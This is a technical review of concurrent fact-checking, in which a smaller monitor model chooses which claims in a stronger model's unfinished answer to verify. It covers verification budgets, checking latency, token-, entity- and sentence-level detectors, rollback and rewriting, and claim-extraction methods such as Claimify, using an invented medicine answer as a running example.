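# Choosing which claims to verify while a stronger model is writing

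## Why a small monitor must choose what to check

A large language model can put dozens of factual claims into one answer. Some may be false, and a false claim usually reads just like a true one. One safeguard, called concurrent verification, is to have a second program check parts of the answer while the first model is still writing the rest, so that a correction can arrive before the reader relies on a mistake. The model that writes is called the generator, and the program that checks is called the monitor. The monitor is usually a smaller and cheaper language model, but sometimes it is not a language model at all.

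*MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset for fact-checking medical answers by language models, defines a claim as a statement that "asserts something as true or false" and that evidence can verify. But a text can also imply things it never states. For example, two true sentences placed side by side can suggest that one event caused the other. A monitor that ignores such implications will miss some errors, so it is more useful to define a claim as anything the text states or implies that can be true or false.

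The verification budget is how much checking the monitor can do on one text, measured in checks, seconds or computation. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) expresses it as *b* checks on a text with *n* claims. Verification becomes difficult when *b* is much smaller than *n*.

Suppose someone asks a model about a medicine. The answer makes 40 assertions, 4 of them false, and the monitor has a budget of 12 checks. The example is invented, and so are its four errors:

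- The answer cites a clinical trial that never took place.
- It gives a wrong dose, twice a day where the label says once.
- It reports that a group of patients began the medicine and, in the next sentence, that their headaches stopped. Both sentences are true. Their order implies that the medicine stopped the headaches, which it did not.
- It states that the medicine has no known interactions with other drugs, which is false.

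So 39 of the 40 assertions are stated in the text, and the remaining one, the causal link, is not. An error rate of one in ten is plausible. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, people marked 5 of 100 sampled claims as unsupported. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 41% of claims were unsupported in one set of answers by GPT-4o and four small open models. An unsupported claim may still be true, because a search can miss the page that supports it.

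### Why the checker is weaker than the writer

The most obvious reason to use a small model as the monitor is price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a token being about three-quarters of a word. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, cost $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written in September 2026, according to *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports* (2026). A checker mostly reads, and reading with Luna is 40 times cheaper.

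A small model can be a competent checker. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) splits fact-checking into steps (plan the searches, run them, summarise each page, weigh the evidence, give a verdict) and uses Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for all of them. It judged 76.4% of 500 real-world claims correctly. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 76.0% on a sample of 100, which was no measurable improvement. Without web evidence, the small model scored only 52.0%, so its competence depends on searching, which is slow.

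Another reason is independence, because a generator that re-reads its own answer may repeat the misconception that produced the error. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), three leading models graded their own and one another's solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, a total of 1,860 steps that human experts had also marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the others'. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so part of that gap comes from mistakes that are hard for any model to spot, and the result supports independence only weakly. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) instead uses a computer algebra system, which does not share a language model's misconceptions. Its program pulls each completed equation out of the model's output, puts numbers into both sides and compares the results.

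That system also shows why checking can be easier than writing. Deriving a formula requires a strategy for solving the problem, but the program can test one with arithmetic alone. If the left side comes to -0.193 and the right side to 0.140, the step is wrong. Each test takes 22 to 25 milliseconds. Similarly, a monitor can check a dose against the drug's label without using any pharmacology.

Pandit and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry in language models. For each problem, they compared the share of steps a model had written correctly with the share it later graded correctly, and the second was nearly always higher. A grader that approved every step would match the first share, so a higher score means the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proves a related result for human readers. A reader with limited resources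 can decide whether to accept a conclusion by questioning the model and checking the details it supplies, without reproducing the argument, provided that each detail is easy enough to check.

Even so, not every small model is a usable monitor. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders, and the weaker ones approved almost every step.

### How far behind a check-everything monitor falls

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives an output speed of 62.2 tokens per second, and the article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. Rajendhran and colleagues counted about 16 checkable claims in answers averaging 298 tokens, and 20 in answers averaging 366, which is one claim per 18 or 19 tokens, or about seven per hundred words. At that density, the medicine answer is about 745 tokens, or 560 words. At 62.2 tokens per second, the generator finishes it in 12 seconds and produces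 a new claim every 0.3 seconds.

Now the checking. The first three rows below use average times from Putta and colleagues. The last two use timings from *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports* for judgement alone, with the reference text already in hand and three requests running at once. (Jev is a fast judging model.)

| Kind of check | Seconds | Time for all 40 claims | Claims checked in 12 seconds |
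|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B with web search, on one H100 chip | 66 per claim | 44 minutes | 0 |
| o4-mini with web search | 32 per claim | 21 minutes | 0 |
| GPT-4o with built-in search | 1 per claim | 40 seconds | about 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no search | 2.9–4.3 per three claims | 40–60 seconds | 6–12 |
| Jev, no search | 0.6–1.2 per three claims | 8–17 seconds | 27–40 |

The small model with web search is still checking its first claim when the answer ends. The one-second checker checks about 12 claims, the budget in the example. Only Jev comes close to keeping up, because it is given the evidence.

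Faster pipelines narrow the gap between checking and writing speed but don't close it. The older system that Rajendhran and colleagues set out to replace needs about 60 model and search calls, and 100 seconds, to check a 14-sentence answer. Their model is 6.6 times faster, taking roughly 15 seconds, but a current generator writes an answer of that length in about 6.

Running checks in parallel can keep pace with the generator, but at 3.3 claims a second and 66 seconds per check, a long text needs about 220 simultaneous checks. The medicine answer needs all 40 at once, and the last verdict still arrives more than a minute after the last sentence. Checking every claim also adds to the price of the answer, whose 745 tokens cost 3 cents to write at Fable 5.2 prices, excluding any hidden reasoning. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gave its judging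 model up to 16,000 characters of evidence per claim, or about 4,000 tokens. Reading that much for 40 claims costs about 3 cents with Luna and $1.30 with Fable 5.2, before any search fees. Checking every claim with that much evidence therefore doubles the price of the answer with a small monitor like Luna, and multiplies it by more than 40 with a monitor as expensive as the generator.

A monitor can save many searches by checking related claims together. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained small models to group claims about the same person or thing, and to search once for a group only if the model was less than highly confident in at least one of its claims. Their 8-billion-parameter version ran 3.14 searches per answer, compared with 16 to 107 for earlier pipelines. But a model that skips some groups is still choosing what to check. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that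 human fact-checkers also have limited resources and often triage, for example by taking the most harmful claims first.

How much can good choosing gain? You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, models a cheap screening of *K* items followed by costly verification of *B* of them. Let *p* be the share of items worth verifying, and *J* the information, in bits, that the screening score carries about whether an item is one of them. The share of checks that land on a worthwhile item then has a ceiling of roughly

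$$p + 0.59\sqrt{\frac{JK}{B}}.$$

In the medicine answer, if the false claims are the ones worth verifying, *p* is 0.1, *K* is 40 and *B* is 12. With an uninformative screen, 10% of checks hit an error, or 1.2 of the 12 on average. Knowing exactly which claims are false would take 0.47 bits per claim. A screen that supplies 0.02 bits per claim could raise the hit rate to at most 25%, or three hits. The actual rate may be lower, and You's analysis assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen. Still, the upper limit rises with the square root of the information, so the first small amount helps most, and even a crude ranking may be worth having.

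### Four places where an error can escape

An error gets through if the monitor never extracts the claim, extracts it but does not select it for checking, selects it but lacks enough evidence, or checks it and wrongly passes it.

The monitor cannot rank a claim it never extracts, however large its budget. The program built by Elimelech and colleagues reads equations, so it misses mistakes in ordinary prose. Language models extract more, but not everything. The single-pass model of Rajendhran and colleagues left out 15% of the claims that the slower pipeline had listed. In the medicine answer, the monitor would probably miss the false causal link, because no sentence states it.

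Of the ways a small monitor can miss an error, only skipping a claim is deliberate. If it can check 12 of 40 claims, 28 go unchecked however it chooses. If a wrong dose is among those 28, it reaches the reader, even though checking the label would have caught the error.

Even after the monitor picks a claim, the evidence can fall short. A search that finds no drug interaction does not prove that none exists. A search for the invented trial also returns nothing, so the system needs a rule for interpreting empty results. But a verdict of "not enough information" does not always mean that the evidence is missing. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims, first with small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, although the model had been given the complete evidence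 for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of those 33. It gave a definite verdict on the other 18, but the program's validation rules overturned it. On one claim about Labor Day, the model correctly reasoned that the evidence refuted the claim but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules found no passage to back that verdict and replaced it with "not enough information". Missing evidence matters more when conditions are harder, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points with the full source collections.

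Finally, a check can end in the wrong verdict. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a checker labels an unsupported claim as supported. Qwen3-8B, with no search or special training, made this error on 89% of unsupported claims in both of their benchmarks. With training and search, the rate was 42% on one benchmark and 36% on the other. These rates are high for a monitor whose approval is supposed to be reliable, and errors from stronger generators tend to be harder to catch.

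A bigger budget reduces only the selection loss. A monitor that could run all 40 checks would still miss a causal link it had never listed and approve some of the errors it examined.

### What evidence there is

No published experiment records which claims a weaker monitor picks from a stronger model's unfinished text. Existing work covers either unfinished text or the choice of which claims to check, but not both.

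Systems that check during generation mostly avoid choosing which claims to check. Elimelech and colleagues test every equation that passes their filters. In *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025) use a 7-billion-parameter model to judge every sentence in turn. They could not run it alongside the generator, so they counted tokens instead of measuring time in seconds. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) labels names and other entities as they appear instead of checking claims, on the grounds that extracting claims means waiting for whole sentences.

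Systems that choose what to check work on finished text or on isolated claims. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), whether the checker searches for evidence on a claim depends on its own confidence. *BudgetVerify* (2026) learns how much verification a financial answer should get as a whole, not which parts to verify. Zheng and colleagues come closest, with small models that choose which groups of claims to search for, but those models were trained for the task and work on complete answers. Accuracy also did not rise steadily with the models' confidence. Final verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims.

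Deciding what a small monitor should check therefore means reasoning from related research. Experiments on verification during generation measure the benefits and drawbacks of early correction. Fact-checking research measures how well systems extract, rank and judge claims, mostly in finished text. Other studies compare ways to allocate a limited checking budget, some under generous assumptions. Bańka and Chudziak, for instance, pick claims at random and give the monitor a perfect checker. The theory of inspection and persuasion considers a writer who can adapt to the checks.

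## Running checks while the text is being written

The designer of a monitor that runs during generation must decide which piece of text it checks, whether generation pauses until the check finishes, and what happens when a check fails. Each decision makes some errors impossible to catch or correct, however the monitor ranks claims.

### Which piece of text to check

The smallest unit to check is the token. A token-level monitor scores every token as it appears and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so there is no need to select which tokens to check. The time this adds depends on how the score is produced. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) timed three designs that detect unsafe content rather than false statements, using a generator with 0.6 billion parameters. A separate guard model of the same size increased the time per token by 84–89%. A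 probe, which is a small classifier that reads the generator's internal state, added less than 2%. Their own design runs an adapted version of the generator's upper layers in the same step as the original, sharing its weights, and added 3–4%. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe responses, the guard detected 85% of unsafe responses, the shared design 84% and the probe 72%.

False statements are harder to spot token by token. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, asks how many tokens pass between the start of a false passage and the alarm. Suppose false alarms may come no more than once in γ tokens of sound text, and each token of a false passage supplies on average *D* units of statistical evidence. For large γ, no detector can have an average delay much below

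$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D}.$$

With one false alarm per 100 tokens and Itkin's estimate of 3.5 units per token, the limit is 4.6/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. Actual detectors are much slower. On 2,700 generated answers in which annotators had marked the hallucinations, every detector caught less than a third of the onsets. The best ones had an average delay of 11–13 tokens on the onsets they caught, and 56–66 tokens when misses are included. A false passage lasts about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm comes as the passage is ending. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the medicine answer would also get about seven false alarms, although it contains only four errors.

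Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use a larger unit, the named entity: a person, place, date, citation and so on. An entity has a clear first and last token. A claim usually has to be reworded before anyone can look it up, and the reworded version no longer lines up with the tokens that a detector must learn to score. To get training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and mark it as supported, unsupported or lacking information. They counted the last two groups together as hallucinated. They then trained a linear probe, which gives token *i* the score

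$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b).$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the list of numbers the generator computes near its final layer for the token, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

On text by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing would give 0.5. A version that also adjusts the generator slightly reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71. The probes did equally well on medical questions they had not seen in training. But the better version caught only 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of supported ones. In an answer with 36 supported entities and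 4 hallucinated ones, that means about three correct flags and four false ones.

The labels contain errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The AUC therefore measures agreement with the labels, which may differ from agreement with the facts.

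A probe of this kind reads the generator's hidden states, so only someone who runs the generator can attach it. Unlike a separate small model, it also has no knowledge of its own to compare with the generator's. Obeso and colleagues tested something closer to an outside monitor by passing one model's text through another model and its probe. The AUC usually changed by only 0.02–0.04. But every probe did worse on text by larger models than on text by smaller ones, perhaps because larger models' text includes true facts that smaller models haven't learned.

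Elimelech and colleagues check equations, using pattern-matching rules to find newly completed expressions after each chunk of output. A chain such as *a = b = c* becomes two claims, *a = b* and *b = c*. Filters then remove equations that seem to assert nothing testable: definitions with a lone symbol on one side, trivially short expressions, and equations whose sides contain different symbols, such as *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0, which sets a condition for *x* and is not meant to be true for every *x*. The filters also remove some equations worth testing. Checking each remaining equation has four possible outcomes: the equation holds, it fails, the algebra program cannot evaluate it, or time runs out. Only a failure interrupts the generator. "Holds" means only that the two sides agreed at the sampled numbers.

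The program cannot read prose, and it tests each equation without the problem statement or the preceding steps. If a model misreads the question or starts from the wrong formula, but then does the algebra correctly, every test passes. In the experiments, the program found a failed equation in 22–72% of wrong answers, depending on the model. Testing equations without context can also cause false alarms. For example, √(*x*² + 2*x* + 1) = *x* + 1 is wrong when *x* is below −1 but right in a problem that restricts *x* to positive values.

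Most text has few equations, and the facts that matter may be scattered through pages of reasoning. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) gets these facts by prompting the generator for them. In the puzzle experiments, after every 40 paragraph breaks, the system starts a second run of the same model from the text so far and prompts it to report what a checker needs, such as the moves made so far through a maze. Ordinary code then tests those moves against the rules while the original run continues. An earlier version instead prompted the generator to write its reasoning in a format that code could parse. In both versions, the generator helps produce the checker's input, so if it misreports a move, the code tests the wrong move.

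On the maze problems, extraction errors were rare. Of about 12,000 extracted states, 5 were wrong and 15 were missing. Maze states are short and well defined, though, and a summary of open-ended prose would probably contain more mistakes. In customer-service tasks, Bhat and colleagues used a separate model with 3 billion parameters for part of the extraction, reading values such as account numbers from users' messages. It made no errors in 398 cases, and replacing it with GPT-5.4 changed the results by at most 0.4 points. The code that does the checking is harder to provide. A large model writes it in advance from a policy document, so it covers only what can be stated as a rule. It can confirm that a refund goes to the original payment method, but it can't check whether two drugs interact unless someone has supplied a list of interactions.

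Checking whole sentences covers the widest range of statements. In Streaming-VR, a system by Ko and colleagues, a version of Mistral 7B receives each new sentence and the ones before it, then labels the new sentence true or false. It was trained on passages in which GPT-4o had inserted false information into the last sentence. On test sentences made the same way, it was right 86.8% of the time for ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers, and 81.7% for QuoteSum, where answers draw on several sources. Naturally occurring errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. A sentence can also contain several claims, and a single label does not identify which of them is false.

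For the medicine answer, the choice of unit already limits which of the four errors a monitor could find:

| Unit | Invented trial | Wrong dose | False causal link | "No known interactions" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Yes | Perhaps, if the dose counts as an entity | No | No |
| Equation | No | No | No | No |
| State reported by a fork | Only with a register of trials | Only with the label's dose | No | Only with a list of interactions |
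| Sentence | Yes | Yes | Only if the verifier judges both sentences together | Yes |

### Whether the generator waits

If the generator waits for each sentence to be checked, it never builds on an unchecked one, but the answer takes longer. The medicine answer takes 12 seconds to write at a rate of 14 sentences every six seconds, so it has about 28 sentences. Pausing one second to check each sentence would increase the total to about 40 seconds.

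If the generator keeps writing during a check, correct text arrives without delay, but text written in the meantime may have to be discarded if the check fails. At 62.2 tokens per second, the generator writes fewer than two tokens during a 25-millisecond check and 62 tokens, or about three more claims, during a one-second check. The algebra checks of Elimelech and colleagues are so quick that rollbacks discarded an average of only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens per question.

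Ko and colleagues work out how long a reader would wait if their verifier and rewriter ran alongside the generator. For an answer of *N* sentences that needs *R* replacement tokens in all, with *t<sub>v</sub>* seconds per verdict and *t<sub>r</sub>* seconds per replacement token, the wait at the end is

$$\max\left(t_v,\ \frac{R}{N}\,t_r\right),$$

because only the last sentence is still in progress. The formula assumes that the checker keeps up. A sentence takes about 0.4 seconds to write, and if a verdict takes longer, checks pile up unless several run at once.

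Ko and colleagues could not run this version, so they cut finished answers into sentences and gave them to the verifier one at a time. Because the generator never continued from a corrected sentence, the experiment cannot show whether an early correction prevents later errors. GPT-4o generated 39.8% fewer tokens on ASQA and 31.5% fewer on QuoteSum when it replaced only the rejected sentences than when it rewrote whole answers. With LLaMA-3.1 8B as the rewriter, the correction step alone took 3.07 seconds per question when done sentence by sentence and 5.98 seconds when done on whole answers.

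A system can also wait for checks only before steps that can't be undone. Bhat and colleagues run most checks in parallel but hold back any action that changes something outside the model, such as issuing a refund, until its check has passed. When the output is text for a reader, showing it is the step that can't be undone. A system could display everything one second late, which would delay the first word but not slow the text after that. One second would be long enough for an algebra check or a fast judging model, but not for a web search.

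### What happens after a failed check

The simplest response to a detected error is to stop writing. The check then only has to detect that there is an error, not locate it, which takes less computation. In *Reading Decisions Before Spans*, Gong and Chen (2026) took a 2-billion-parameter verifier that normally writes out a list of errors with their locations, and stopped it once it had chosen between an empty list and a first entry. On 2,015 responses by coding agents, this used 85% less computation and was just as accurate.

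But stopping also discards whatever was correct. Obeso and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B abstain whenever any token's probe score crossed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of a set of short factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised the share of attempts that were right, but any meaningful reduction in hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The loss would be greater for long answers. If an error-free answer contained 36 entities, each with an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the system would stop 98% of such answers.

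A gentler option is a warning, where the monitor leaves the text in place and marks the doubtful part, for instance by shading each token according to its score. A false alarm may then distract the reader, but it does not remove a correct sentence. However, when the marked text is wrong, the generator continues writing from the error.

Rolling back means deleting the text after the error and letting the generator try again. Elimelech and colleagues instead leave the failed equation in place and add a short remark that gives the two values that disagree, phrased as the model's own second thought. The model has to find the correction itself. They tested this on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, with five attempts at each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B, and answers became 6–7% longer.

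These gains of 1.4 to 5.6 points came from the answers in which a check failed. For Qwen3-30B, a check failed in 53% of answers, and their accuracy rose by 10.2 points, which accounts for nearly the whole improvement (0.53 × 10.2 = 5.4). For Qwen3-4B, a check failed in 22% of answers, and their accuracy rose by 6.0 points. Accuracy on the remaining answers did not measurably change. About 82% of Qwen3-30B's net gain came from problems that it had solved in one, two or three of four other attempts. So rollback mostly fixes slips on problems the model can already solve. It may not fix a wrong dose, because a generator that doesn't know the right dose cannot recover it by trying again.

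Rollback also needs a limit, or the generator and the checker could loop forever. Elimelech and colleagues allow three rollbacks per question and let later errors pass. Bhat and colleagues allow five corrections, after which the system returns "No solution". A reader of the medicine answer might prefer an imperfect answer to none, but someone whose bank account an agent is about to change probably would not. Generating text that is later deleted also uses computation. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), which runs compilers and tests on partly translated programs, counts discarded tokens against the generation budget, so each rollback leaves less for finishing the program.

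The remaining option, used in Streaming-VR, is to have another model rewrite the rejected sentence. The generator then doesn't have to produce the correction, but the result depends on the rewriter. Ko and colleagues found little improvement, and in several settings a decline, when Mistral 7B was both verifier and rewriter. When GPT-4o was the rewriter, answers by the two small generators mostly improved.

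### A weak checker on a strong writer

GPT-4o's own answers got worse when it rewrote them. On ASQA without reference passages, their score fell from 35.7 to 32.2 when GPT-4o rewrote the sentences that Mistral 7B had rejected, and to 32.3 when it rewrote whole answers. The score combines similarity to a reference answer with a measure of factual correctness, and the factual part alone fell from 34.8 to 29.4. The same procedure raised the score of Mistral 7B's answers from 26.4 to 32.3 and of LLaMA-3.1 8B's from 28.4 to 32.2. Answers from all three models ended with about the same score, which suggests that the final quality depended mainly on the rewriting. Ko and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o over-corrected answers that were already good.

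The same checker can help one writer and harm another. Suppose it judges 86.8% of true sentences and 86.8% of false ones correctly. If 40 of a weak writer's 100 sentences are false, the checker catches 35 of them and wrongly rejects 8 true ones. If only 10 of a stronger writer's 100 sentences are false, it catches 9 and wrongly rejects 12, so more than half of the sentences that get rewritten were already true.

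The amount of rewriting fits this explanation. GPT-4o produced 62 replacement tokens per answer for its own text and 64 for LLaMA's, although its own answers were better to begin with. Both models' answers averaged about 100 tokens. The verifier apparently rejected the stronger writer's sentences about as often as the weaker one's. False alarms may not be the only cause, though. GPT-4o had no new evidence when rewriting its own answers, so it had nothing to correct them with even when a rejection was justified. When the prompt included five reference passages, the loss shrank to 0.6 points.

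A stronger writer's errors are also harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's finished answers in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, without access to the correct answers. When the writer was stronger, the checkers rejected a much smaller share of its wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of its correct ones. On difficult problems they also rejected more correct answers. A bigger checker does not always help more. With strong writers, GPT-4o sometimes improved the results no more than Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither improved them much.

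Bhat and colleagues prove conditions under which intervening cannot lower the chance that a text is correct at any given step. They assume that a correct text is more likely to stay correct than a wrong one is to recover unaided. Feedback on a real error must also repair it at least as often as the generator would alone. Finally, either the checker never flags correct text, or a false flag is no more likely to derail the text than no flag would be. Streaming-VR probably fails this last condition when GPT-4o is the writer, since a false flag leads straight to a rewrite. Where false flags are likely, Bhat and colleagues propose milder feedback, telling the generator to consider a point "if appropriate", so that a strong generator can keep a sentence that was right.

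### Judging text that is not finished

A model may correct or qualify a claim later in the text. Suppose the medicine answer had said that the drug has no known interactions, and had added in the next sentence, "apart from those with blood thinners". A check run after the first sentence would have marked the claim as false just before the model qualified it. Reasoning models often correct themselves in this way. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), which sets rules for labelling steps in mathematical reasoning, separates steps that build on an earlier mistake from steps that correct it or start afresh, and counts the corrective steps as correct. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores separately whether the current step is wrong and whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong. A monitor that makes neither distinction may interrupt a generator that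 is already fixing its error.

Waiting for more text would help, but it loses some of the advantage of checking early. One compromise is to allow a third verdict. The rule-checking code of Bhat and colleagues returns "unknown" when the text does not yet contain the values it needs, and generation continues. Ko and colleagues' verifier can return only true or false, so it must return one of them as soon as each sentence ends.

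*DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector on complete answers to difficult multiple-choice questions, then tested how much accuracy it lost when shown only the beginning of each answer. Its AUC was 4.9 points higher with the whole answer than with the first 5%. That loss is small, but the detector was predicting whether the answer would be wrong, which the question alone may partly reveal. Judging a single claim before its last word may be harder. Obeso and colleagues point out that in "born in 2002", the mistake may lie entirely in the final digits.

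Some claims have no single place in the text where a check could start. In the medicine answer, two true sentences together imply a false causal link. A sentence-level verifier with access to the earlier text could in principle detect it, but the one in Streaming-VR was trained only on examples in which the mistake was within the last sentence. Even an explicit claim can depend on earlier sentences, for example when "it" refers to a drug named two sentences back, and turning such sentences into separate claims is an additional task.

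Finally, errors can spread while a check is pending. Ko and colleagues call an answer derailed if every sentence from the first false one to the end is false. Among LLaMA-3.1 8B's answers with at least one false sentence, 26.3% on ASQA and 48.9% on QuoteSum were derailed. These figures probably overstate the spread of errors, because an answer whose only false sentence is its last one counts as derailed, and a model that is weak on a topic will make several unrelated mistakes. Also, the fine-tuned verifier, not people, labeled the sentences as true or false.

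Bhat and colleagues provide better evidence for correcting early. They ran the same checking code either during reasoning or only on final answers, with up to four attempts in each case. On maze problems, checking at the end gave 88.8% correct answers, while checking along the way gave 97.9% but used a third more tokens. In a game where the player must combine four numbers to make 24, both methods reached 99.5%, but checking along the way used 69% of the tokens of an unchecked run and checking at the end used 106%. In both tasks, each step depends on the ones before it. In the medicine answer, a wrong dose does not make the next sentence about side effects false, so catching it early would save less.

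## Dividing the text into claims

An algebra program can test an equation exactly as the generator wrote it, but prose must be prepared first. Most fact-checking systems start with two operations. Decomposition splits the text into short claims that the verifier, the part of the monitor that judges claims, can judge one at a time. Decontextualization rewrites each claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text, for instance by replacing "it" with the name of the medicine. The monitor then chooses which of these claims to check.

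### One good split and three bad ones

Suppose the medicine's name is X and the answer contains these two sentences: "The usual dose for adults with healthy kidneys is 50 mg twice a day. It has no known interactions with other drugs." Both are false, since the label says once a day and X does interact with other drugs. Here are four ways to split them:

| Split | Resulting claims | Effect |
|---|---|---|
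| Good | "The usual single dose of X for adults with healthy kidneys is 50 mg." "Adults with healthy kidneys usually take X twice a day." "X has no known interactions with other drugs." | Each error gets its own verdict |
| Too fine | "X has a usual dose." "Some adults have healthy kidneys." "The dose is 50 mg." "Other drugs exist." (and so on) | Checks go to trivial truths, and the dose no longer says which patients it is for |
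| Too coarse | Both sentences as a single claim | One verdict covers two errors, so a correction may fix only one of them |
| Changed meaning | "Adults with healthy kidneys usually take X once a day." | The claim is true, so the error disappears |

The case in the last row can happen because the decomposer is usually a language model with knowledge of its own. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a text with a false birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the decomposer writes down the correct date instead, the verifier approves the claim and the false date stays in the text.

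Changes of meaning seem uncommon. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated its source and 13 that made no sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, including five slight shifts of meaning. Neither check counted silent corrections separately.

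Medical text is harder to split into claims than the biographies used to test many of these systems. *MedScore* (2025) points out that medical statements often hold only under certain conditions. For example, "The usual dose of X is 50 mg" may be right for one patient and dangerous for another. The paper's method keeps those conditions inside the claim, and it extracted up to three times as many valid facts as earlier methods.

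### From atomic facts to verifiable claims

Later systems followed the method of FActScore (2023), which prompts a language model with eight worked examples to split sentences into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each. A verifier compares each fact with Wikipedia, and the score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. FActScore was designed to grade finished biographies, for which a few missed or badly worded claims matter little.

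SAFE (2024) uses FActScore's splitting prompt with some additions, then a second prompt to replace pronouns and other vague references. It checks the claims against Google results. VeriScore (2024) splits and rewrites sentences in one prompt, keeps times and places attached to the claims they modify, and can return "no verifiable claim" for a sentence.

These choices greatly change the number of claims, *n*, even for the same text. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran SAFE and VeriScore with GPT-4o-mini on 380 answers averaging 465 words. SAFE produced 94 claims per answer and VeriScore 34, so 12 checks would cover 13% of SAFE's list but 35% of VeriScore's. A long list of trivial truths can also make an answer look more accurate than it is.

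### How Claimify extracts claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a more careful extractor. A simple program first splits the answer into sentences. A language model then processes each sentence in three stages, using the user's question and some neighbouring sentences as context.

1. Selection: the model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable. It returns the sentence unchanged, returns only the verifiable part, or discards it. From "X is a wonderful medicine that comes in 50 mg tablets", it should keep only the part about the tablets.
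2. Disambiguation: the model looks for words that could refer to more than one thing, and for grammar that allows more than one reading. "X relieves headaches and nausea in adults and children" could mean that both groups get both benefits, or that adults get one and children the other. The model settles on a reading only if a group of readers would probably agree on it. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear.
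3. Decomposition: the model splits what remains into claims that stand alone. It puts inferred words in brackets, as in "X has no known interactions [with other drugs]", because they are less reliable than words in the text.

To measure what gets lost, Metropolitansky and Larson break each sentence into elements, or pieces of information, label each one verifiable or unverifiable, and check whether the extracted claims cover it. For example, the sentence "X is a wonderful medicine that comes in 50 mg tablets and works within an hour" has two verifiable elements, the tablet size and how quickly the medicine works, and one unverifiable element, "wonderful". If a method extracts only "X is a wonderful medicine", it succeeds on a sentence-level measure because it found a claim in a sentence that contains one. On the element-level measure, it makes two omissions and one mistaken inclusion. A verifiable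 element counts as covered even if a claim only implies it, but an unverifiable element counts as a mistake only if a claim states it explicitly.

The test used 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences and found a factual claim in 63% of them. The table shows the element-level results and the share of claims that follow from the source text. DnD is another system that splits and rewrites in one prompt.

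| Method | Verifiable elements covered | Covered elements that are verifiable | Claims that follow from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 81.7% | 96.6% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

If each of the 39 assertions stated in the medicine answer were one element, Claimify would list about 34 of them and VeriScore about 22. VeriScore lists almost no claims that can't be checked, partly because it leaves out 44% of the material. SAFE covers as much as Claimify but also lists many claims that no one can check, which would quickly use up a small budget.

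GPT-4o both extracted the claims and judged the coverage in these tests. The element-level figures come only from the 81% of sentences where its labels matched the annotators'. A hand check of 80 sentences confirmed 97% of the coverage labels, so the large differences between methods are probably real.

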